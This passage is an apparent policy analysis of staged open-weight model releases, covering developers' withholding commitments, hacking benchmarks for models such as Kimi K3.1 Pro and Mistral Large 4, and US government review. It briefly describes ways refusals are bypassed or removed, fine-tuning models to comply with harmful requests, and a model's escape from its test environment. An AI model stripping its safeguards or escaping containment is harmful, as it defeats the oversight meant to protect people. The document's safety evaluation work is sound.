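### Step 5: Give vetted researchers access to the internals

Some safety research requires white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and to the calculations inside it as it runs. Thinking Machines compares this research to crash-testing cars, and its examples concern how shallow refusals are. Researchers have found that they can bypass refusals with specially optimised text or remove them by blocking a single direction in the model's internal calculations, and that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines argues that researchers could discover this only because they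 had open weights.

One argument against a long wait is that it slows some of the research that might make release safer, because a few approved researchers can't replace everyone who would study a public model.

To avoid leaks, the laboratory can have researchers run their experiments on its own machines, but the researchers then depend on the laboratory, which can see what they are studying. A new way to remove refusals should not be enough to delay release, because the laboratory should have assumed from the start that attackers would remove them. A cheap method that makes the model much better at breaking into networks should be enough to delay release.

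### Step 6: Review the evidence

For example, Thinking Machines' review of Inkling mainly assessed marginal risk compared with existing open models, because neither Inkling model was among the most capable. The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of running and customising them, would make dangerous skills easier to use.

The company ran three kinds of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second tested how they handled harmful requests, including tasks in which they used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open models. Where the four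 outside organisations assessed skills, they didn't identify any that would meaningfully raise the risk, and where they assessed safeguards, they didn't find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help and stayed comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

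That conclusion is plausible, because people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in these areas. But Thinking Machines describes training the models only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking, so a determined attacker might get more out of Inkling than the study found. The company also reports its conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were. It describes testing before release but no period of monitored public use, so Inkling is a better example of a review than of the whole staged plan.

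The flaw-finding model would be a much harder case to decide. Thinking Machines admits that it doesn't yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how uncertainty should affect that decision. It also doesn't know which changes in capability or ease of access should cause a pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.

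A laboratory will have to act before that framework is ready, but it can write down its own answers before Step 2, when it doesn't yet know which answers would let it publish. It might decide to publish only if the retrained model completes at most two more break-ins than the best downloadable model and nine in ten of its chosen defenders have installed their fixes. Without numbers like these, a review tends to confirm whatever the company already wanted to do. These particular numbers are invented, and another laboratory could defend different ones.

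The review should also cover how many people could run the model. Mistral's published examples for Large 4 use eight graphics processors, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

### Step 7: Publish, extend or withhold

If the laboratory publishes a model, it should publish the version it tested. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral was still training Large 4 when the preview opened on 6 October. The weights released later that month had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which Mistral credits with improving the model's coding and defensive hacking skills. Unless Mistral kept giving its testers the newest version, they spent part of the month examining a weaker model than the one the public received. A laboratory that wants to keep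 training should repeat its main tests on the final weights.

An extension of the closed period needs a specific task and a new end date, so that outsiders can check the reason for it. For example, a developer might extend the period by two months so that the makers of hospital record systems can ship 40 listed fixes.

The laboratory can also change the model. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous skills don't come automatically with general intelligence. Much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents. A developer might be able to leave those documents out of training without much effect on ordinary use. The company calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out what the developer removed. This approach seems less promising for hacking, which shares more skills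 with ordinary programming, though Moonshot has tried it.

A developer can also publish one version of a model and withhold another. Mistral published Large 4 but gives a specialised hacking variant only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense. Like licensing the sensitive parts of a model, this gives only temporary protection.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, it should set a date to look again, since defences may have improved by then.

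### How long developers have actually waited

Three large open models in 2026 went through a period of hosted access before their developers published the weights.

| Model | Hosted launch | Date promised for the weights | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 4 November | 4 November | 12 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | By the end of October | 29 October | 23 days |

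Both companies kept their promises. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms the July date. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the K3.1 Pro weights appeared on Wednesday 4 November. IT之家 dates both the launch and the weights a day later, probably because of the time difference with China. Mistral's announcement promised only the end of October, although Cybernews reported a date of 27 October, which would make the release two days late.

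The gap before Kimi K3's weights came out had some safety value because it let the British and American institutes publish their test results four days before the release. But the model's escape from its test environment drew attention in August, when the weights were already public. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model. Preparing that material could explain the eleven-day gap without any safety motive.

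Moonshot took its main safety measure for K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from the training data, before the hosted launch. Twelve days was a short time for outsiders to check the result, because K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3. On Moonshot's own test, it solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for K3. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, IT之家 lists 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, while the institutes measured 32% for K3. Different testers produced the ExploitBench scores, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is large. Moonshot could reply that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

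Mistral has the strongest claim to have used its closed period for safety. It arranged testing by security companies and state authorities and gave them a less restricted model. But it promised the weights on the same day it announced the testing, so the testers had about three weeks regardless of what they found. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that, according to Mistral, testing with governments and corporate users had also helped to improve the model's performance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, attributes the higher scores to the extra training. Mistral said it had adapted its safeguards because the model could make real attacks easier, but safeguards help little once the weights are public.

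All three gaps also gave the developers the commercial advantages of hosted access, which partly continue after publication. Companies need a commercial licence from Mistral to sell hosted access to Large 4, and those earning more than $20 million a year need an agreement with Moonshot to sell hosted access to K3.1 Pro. A gap can serve both testing and commercial purposes. Outsiders can tell these apart most easily when a bad test result delays publication, which did not happen with any of these models.

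### Why OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice

In 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 so that it could improve the model. It had planned the release for early summer, but on 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model would come later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time.

On 11 July, Altman announced another delay to the launch, which had been planned for the following week. This time he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas before an irreversible release, and that it did not know how long this would take. OpenAI used the worst-case fine-tuning tests to decide that release was acceptable, and published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after the announcement.

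The second delay lasted about as long as Mistral's gap, but OpenAI set no end date, so it could have held the model back longer if the tests had gone badly. Without an end date, though, firms that had planned to build on gpt-oss couldn't know when it would arrive. OpenAI also offered no public hosted access while it finished its tests, so hospitals and independent researchers couldn't begin their own work with the model.

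## Developers' own promises to withhold their strongest models

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss under its own policy, not because a law required it. Its policy is to test a model for dangerous skills and hold it back if the results are bad enough. Several other developers that publish weights have made similar conditional commitments. Many of these came out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the severe risks it would not accept, publish a framework for managing them, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own limits. The original signatories included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Nvidia and MiniMax joined later.

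The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits in its framework. Two companies could therefore sign the same text and reach opposite decisions about the flaw-finding model.

### Meta's rules, old and new

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set three levels of risk for its most advanced models. Meta would release moderate-risk models. If a model gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack, Meta would class it as high-risk, not release it, and let only a core research team use it until Meta had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of such an attack and Meta couldn't prevent this, Meta would class the risk as critical and stop developing the model.

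One of the catastrophes Meta listed closely matches the flaw-finding model. In it, a model finds and reliably exploits serious flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can fix them. Human experts would need a month or more to find these flaws, while the model would find them quickly or for much less than the black-market price. Meta would class a model that did all of this as critical. A model that only made a skilled team much faster would probably be high-risk, and Meta would keep its weights private.

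Meta never mentioned rivals' releases in these rules, but a rival's release could loosen them. Every catastrophe on the list had to be "net new", meaning the same kind of attacker couldn't already cause it at the same scale and price with existing tools. Meta said it might remove any that stopped meeting its criteria. If a rival published a model that found such flaws cheaply, the resulting catastrophe would no longer be net new, and Meta's model would no longer "uniquely enable" it. Meta could then publish its model without breaking its promise.

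Meta admitted that nobody could yet measure uplift precisely enough to set a numerical limit, so a leadership team made the final judgement on whether to publish or withhold a model.

Meta replaced these rules on 8 April 2026 in the post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack. As written, this test is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially even when a rival's model would contribute just as much. Meta also added loss of human control to the dangers it tests for. It would develop or deploy a dangerous model only "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated".

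Under the 2026 framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, can approve a model or ask for more tests. Alexandr Wang, who led the development of Meta's newest models, became Chief AI Officer in 2025, so the person responsible for building a model can also approve its release.

Some of Meta's new rules suit open weights well. Meta tests models before adding safeguards and considers how people could enhance the models' capabilities. It also promises to update a model's preparedness report, its public account of the risks and tests, when the model moves from hosted access to open weights. Outsiders would then have evidence about the open version, which cannot be withdrawn after release. However, Meta promises only to publish these reports promptly or "in a timely manner", so a report could appear on the same day as the weights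 or later.

In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the matching 2026 passage, Meta lists weights among the things it shares, as long as this is consistent with its framework, but no longer says it intends to keep publishing them. This makes it easier for Meta to keep a model closed for any reason.

### OpenAI, Google and the other signatories

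In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI said that it would not deploy a model whose risk it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". It acknowledged that this is harder with open weights, and said that if a future model posed severe risks, the way to a safe open release might be "increasing the resilience of the external environment". A laboratory whose model finds software flaws, for example, would wait for hospitals to become harder to attack, because it couldn't make the published model safe by itself.

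OpenAI also said that developers should test how far malicious users could modify an open model, and it later ran such tests on gpt-oss. It thought developers should have to assess catastrophic risk only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because testing could use up much of a small developer's budget. But a cost threshold goes out of date just as a compute threshold does.

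OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

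Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous skills. Before a model that reaches one of these levels becomes generally available, an internal governance body must find its safeguards adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google said that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps those of its stronger Gemini models private, so it has had little reason to use the framework to stop an open release. When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it ran extra tests because the model had become better at science, and reported a low risk that Gemma 3 would help people make harmful substances.

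The remaining signatories have said less that is relevant to open weights. Nvidia scores its models on their capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and assesses those with higher scores more closely. When Mistral announced Large 4, it named a month for publishing the weights but did not name a test result that would stop their release. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not described the attackers they were guarding against. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, but Moonshot made its own promise in October 2026.

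| Promise | Condition for withholding | Tests | Who decides | Promised action | What would allow release later | Effect of a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | "Significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack | Automated tests, red-teaming, uplift studies | A leadership team | "Do not release"; stop development if critical | Safeguards that lower the risk to moderate | The danger may stop being "net new" |
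| Meta, 2026 | The model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack | Tests before safeguards, with tools that raise its skills | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Deploy only with validated safeguards | Safeguards that work | Meta may revisit safeguards as industry practice changes |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Include worst-case fine-tuning for open weights | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Withhold until safeguards are sufficient | Better safeguards or stronger outside defences | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
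| Google | A critical capability level without adequate safeguards | Google's own tests | An internal governance body | No general release | Adequate safeguards | Google's adherence may depend on what others do |
| Seoul commitments | Risk above the company's own limit | The company chooses | The company | Neither develop nor deploy | Risk falls below the limit | No clause |
| Moonshot | The weights would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking skill | Its own hacking test and public ones | Moonshot | Aim not to publish | Training that limits the skill, or a stronger rival | A stronger rival loosens the promise |

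In every row, the developer judges its own model and can later release one it has withheld. It can also rewrite the promise, as Meta did after 14 months.

### What Moonshot did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro through hosted access in October and said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express reported. The statement appeared in a launch announcement, not a safety policy. Published accounts mention no threshold, named decision-maker or outside reviewer.

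However, Moonshot did act on the promise. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills and behaviour. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier says that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but this seems doubtful because some of the tasks were about security.

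Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering on its own unpublished test, xdev-bench-hard. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target with the software's protections switched on. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

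That gap may be only two tasks. The five scores Moonshot has published for this test are 33.3% for Kimi K3, 57.1% for GLM-5.3, 81.0% for K3.1 Pro, 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 90.5% for the unfiltered version. A test with 21 tasks would produce exactly these percentages, for 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved. The total could also be a multiple of 21, but other totals are unlikely. If there are 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered version, a difference that chance could easily explain.

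An attacker can also try more than three times. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would match the unfiltered version's score after four or five attempts. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model may fail some of them no matter how many attempts it gets.

Even if the filtering worked as Moonshot describes, the rise from K3's 33.3% to 81.0% in three months matters more to a hospital than the reduction from 90.5%.

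### How much outsiders can check

Nobody had independently verified the results when The Indian Express reported them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, so outsiders can now run public hacking tests on the released version. But they can't reproduce the comparison between 81.0% and 90.5%, because Moonshot has published neither the test nor the unfiltered version. Moonshot could let a body such as AISI or CAISI examine both, as the two institutes examined K3 in July.

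An early independent result covers only general ability. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave the model long tasks. This is slightly less favorable than Moonshot's own scores, which put the model level with the best closed models on several tests.

Moonshot also claims that K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier. The scores it published alongside the model, which IT之家 reproduced, give partial support:

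| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% | 42.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0% | 34.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0% | 30.4% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7% | 20.7% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | 15.0% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Not given | Not given | 85.7% |

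K3.1 Pro trails all three closed models on both tests where Moonshot gave scores for them. But those models came out in September, less than two months before K3.1 Pro's hosted launch, so the table can't be used to confirm that K3.1 Pro trails models at least three months old. Maier adds that Moonshot took its rivals' scores from leaderboards, company documents and its own runs, so test conditions may have differed.

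K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3 on every test in the table. It isn't clear whether K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model at hacking, because there are no scores for DeepSeek's model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Its release may well have let people download more capable AI than they could before, and Moonshot did not promise to avoid that.

### Could fine-tuning restore the skill?

It probably could, at least for someone with a lot of computing power. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it presumably still has whatever K3 learned about security in its earlier training. Bengio and colleagues describe the advantage of leaving dangerous material out, but that advantage is probably smaller when a developer filters only part of the training.

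The missing material is also fairly easy to replace. Descriptions of known flaws and many practice challenges are public. Training on such challenges did little for gpt-oss, but it might do more for K3.1 Pro, because that model is much stronger at long coding tasks and Moonshot deliberately kept its coding skill.

Cost is an obstacle for small groups. The full-precision weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家, and retraining a model takes more memory than running it. A criminal gang would struggle to retrain a model this large, but a state agency would not. The agency could then share or leak the retrained version, though recipients would still need the hardware to run it.

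Published accounts of the launch don't mention any attempt by Moonshot to train the skill back into the model. The company still has the data it removed, so it is well placed to fine-tune the released version on that data and rerun its own test. If the score returned to about 90% after a short run, the filtering would do little to stop a capable attacker. If it stayed near 81%, other developers would have good reason to copy the method.

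Maier still thinks the comparison is valuable and suggests people could ask other developers to publish one. That seems fair, since Moonshot published a figure that made its own safety measure look modest, and few launch announcements include anything similar.

### What the promise allows as rivals advance

Moonshot's rule compares its models with the best model anywhere, so the level of hacking skill it allows in a published model depends on Moonshot's rivals. A developer following this rule could have published both K3 and K3.1 Pro, even though K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking, because closed models were ahead each time.

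GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and no model can score higher. If Moonshot judged the frontier by ExploitBench, its promise would therefore never again stop a release. Moonshot would have to use a harder test, such as ExploitGym, and move to another when a closed model scored 100% on that one too.

Moonshot's promise also depends on what "absolute frontier" means. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict some of their strongest hacking models to approved partners. If Moonshot counts those models, it could release a model that is better at hacking than anything a criminal can currently use and still say it had not extended the frontier. A promise based on what the public can already use would protect hospitals better.

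The rule is strictest when closed developers stand still, because Moonshot would eventually catch up and then have to hold back.

Moonshot says it trails models that have been public for three months. If that became a firmer rule, it would guarantee defenders at least three months with a hosted model before anyone could download one of equal skill. In July, AISI measured open models' lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, so the rule would rarely delay a typical open release. It would, however, hold back an open developer that had suddenly caught up.

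According to Maier, Moonshot defends its approach by arguing that capability should spread gradually and that open models let defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. Both arguments have some merit. But a rise from 33.3% to 81.0% on Moonshot's own test in three months is hardly gradual, so the first argument gave it some reason to wait longer than twelve days.

### Who has withheld weights, and why

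A developer that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether it is withholding the weights for safety or for profit. One way to tell is to ask how much the company stood to earn by waiting, and whether it released the weights once the safety reason no longer applied.

GPT-2 is the best example of withholding for safety. OpenAI worried in 2019 that people might use the model to write phishing emails, so it released the model in stages, starting with the smallest version. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from the delay because it had no product to sell until 2020.

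That product was hosted access to GPT-3, and OpenAI gave two reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, and it could change or restrict access if people found harmful uses. OpenAI probably meant both. The safety reason no longer applies, because anyone can download much stronger models, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss. OpenAI has still not published GPT-3's weights. The commercial reason may not apply either, since hardly anyone would pay for such an old model now. The weights may still be private only because nobody has reconsidered.

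Commercial interests can also favour publishing. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot couldn't, and the licence helps Moonshot benefit from their success. It requires an agreement from large hosting companies, and Metro Libre reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

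Moonshot also had reasons beyond safety to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, according to The Indian Express. Constantin noted that the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a valuation of about $50 billion and a possible listing in Hong Kong in early 2027. A company in that position would want to avoid its model being used in a major attack. Moonshot might filter less if the pressure eased, though these motives don't make the filtering less useful.

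### Meta's Muse models as a test

Meta is the best case for comparing the two explanations, because within a few months it kept one model closed, opened another and promised to open a third. It had built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, but in 2025 it suggested that it might keep its strongest models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

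Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models. The company first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions didn't add new levels of safety risk. So Meta had both motives from the beginning, but this report alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Meta had a clear commercial motive for withholding Muse Spark's weights. It was privately testing paid access to the model, which *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for business customers. Publishing the weights would have let other companies sell access to the same model.

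On 10 August, Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks". According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), that version was Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's most advanced model on the market.

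Muse Glimmer is weak evidence of Meta's motives. A smaller model is usually less dangerous but also less valuable to sell, so a cautious company and a purely commercial one would both open it first. Muse Spark 1.2 is more informative. If the April model was too dangerous to publish, a stronger successor should normally have been more dangerous, yet Meta was ready to open it four months later.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the change in an essay. According to Fortune, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that Meta's openness was critical to challenging Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. These reasons are mostly competitive and political. A company that had been waiting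 for safety reasons would probably announce what had made release safer, such as a new safeguard or a test result.

The safety explanation is partly defensible. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot had published K3 in July, so criminals could download much stronger models in August than in April. Releasing a Muse model openly would therefore have added less risk than in April, and Meta compares its models with others available outside the company. But under the 2026 framework, a model that only matches its rivals can still contribute substantially to an attack, so the rivals' releases should not have been enough by themselves to justify an open release.

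Commercial motives explain the timing better than safety does, although safety may have affected which parts Meta was willing to open. The strongest evidence would be the updated preparedness report that Meta promises when a model moves from hosted access to open weights. If that report showed that Muse Spark 1.2 was below Meta's threshold even without safeguards, it would be hard to argue that danger had kept the weaker April model closed. The safety explanation would be much more convincing if Meta reported finding a dangerous skill and removing it before releasing the weights.

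## Government review before release in the United States, the European Union and China

A company can change its own promises, so some people want governments to decide when the weights of a dangerous model may be released. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China requires developers to keep a finished model's weights private for a set time. The US government has a voluntary test that excludes open-weight models. The EU requires safety work before release, and China requires some exporters to register first.

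| | Binding | Voluntary or only proposed | Must a developer wait before publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State disclosure laws, and occasional export-control orders to particular companies | Voluntary: government testing of the most capable closed models. Proposed: federal bills on licensing and testing | No |
| European Union | Duties to assess and reduce the risks of the largest models | Voluntary: a Code of Practice that spells out those duties | No set time, but the safety work comes first |
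| China | Registration before some technology exports, and security checks on public AI services | Proposed: export licences for leading models and an export ban on AI that writes malicious software | Only until registration is complete |

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models with advanced hacking skills.

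The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

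The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Xinhua, China's state news agency, blurs this distinction in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which describes the access as falling within the 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no length at all for the partners' access. A developer could therefore comply by giving the government access for a week and the partners access for another week, then releasing the model to everyone.

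An earlier draft of the order, which the administration rejected in May, gave the government more time, up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Because this time is for government testers, shortening it does little harm to defenders. The lack of a minimum period for trusted partners harms them more.

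The order places duties on agencies but not on developers. It also states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing them. An agency therefore can't use the order to make the laboratory with the flaw-finding model delay its release. Congress could still pass a law requiring a delay, and agencies keep any powers other laws give them. The order does not mention open weights.

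Other parts of the order could help hospitals more than the tests do. Trump told the cyber-defence agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the clearinghouse works, it would speed up defenders, which can help more than a longer wait in Commey's model.

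### The GPT-5.6 preview

The American government came closest to a waiting period in June 2026, before the framework existed, when it asked OpenAI to hold back the full launch of GPT-5.6, a closed model. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

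Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI opened the preview to a small group of partners on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July, thirteen days later. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview began, and shared the partners' details with it.

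OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making the process routine. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release and warned that such a process would keep the model from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from it. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. His complaint also applies to the executive order, which gives the government a role in choosing the trusted partners. A hospital that isn't chosen has to wait, regardless of how it would use the model.

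OpenAI could legally have refused, but it probably took the request seriously because the government had just restricted its main rival, Anthropic. On 12 June the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Two weeks later, on the day OpenAI's preview began, Anthropic announced that the government would let it offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The news site Semafor described the reviews in the executive order as "nominally voluntary", and that description also fits the preview.

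However, the preview is a poor template for open-weight releases. Officials could approve customers one at a time because OpenAI kept the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes weights, there is no list of customers to approve. The government could ask an open developer to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. A thirteen-day wait would be about as long as the gaps Moonshot left voluntarily.

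### Whether the exemption covers American models, Chinese models or both

It covers both. The administration described its finished framework to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August, and reporters learned the contents from people who knew about the discussions. The accounts emphasise different countries:

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that open models made by American companies are exempt.
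- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing.
- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported for POLITICO that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, and drew no line between countries.

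These accounts are consistent because headlines about American open models and those about Chinese ones describe different parts of the same exemption. Ramkumar reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills would submit them for testing. The framework's invitation therefore excludes open models, wherever their developers are based, and closed Chinese models.

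Every account relies on unnamed people, which weakens the evidence. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua, drawing on American reports, wrote that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

For now the exemption probably changes little, because few open models would be subject to review anyway. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by months in hacking ability, and even some closed developers' models may fall short of the state of the art. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably would. The people involved also expected companies and officials to disagree about what "state of the art" means.

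The exemption would matter most if an open developer caught up with the closed ones. The government would then test a closed model and skip an equally dangerous open one, the objection Tech Policy Press raised about Meta's Muse Spark. The framework would also give developers a reason to publish their weights to avoid testing, though few companies would give away a leading model to skip a month of tests.

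The government can still test open models, although the framework doesn't cover them. CAISI examined Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI in July, before Moonshot published the weights. The institutes could do this only because Moonshot hosted the model first, and neither had any power over the release date.

Officials disagree about whether to go further. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, praised open-source AI and said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" its approval process. That worry is fair for detailed rules, but much less so for a simple one, such as a requirement to give testers a model 30 days before publishing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if its open rivals had to wait, although its own models would face the same reviews.

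Some officials have considered limits on open-weight models, and the technology industry has objected. In November 2026 the administration was discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The plan would discourage use of the models without delaying any release, and it wasn't clear whether it had much support.

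### Earlier advice, federal bills and state laws

The August exemption continues a policy that two administrations have shared. In 2023 President Biden asked NTIA to study models with widely available weights, and in July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended collecting evidence about risks, comparing it with agreed warning signs, and acting if the evidence became strong enough, for example by restricting access to weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness and left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

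NTIA's advice was reasonable for the models of 2024. But a government that waits for evidence needs someone to gather it and a threshold for acting on it, and NTIA did not set a threshold. The evidence on hacking has since grown much stronger. Yet the August 2026 framework directs the government's main testing programme at closed models, so officials will learn less about the open models that NTIA wanted them to monitor.

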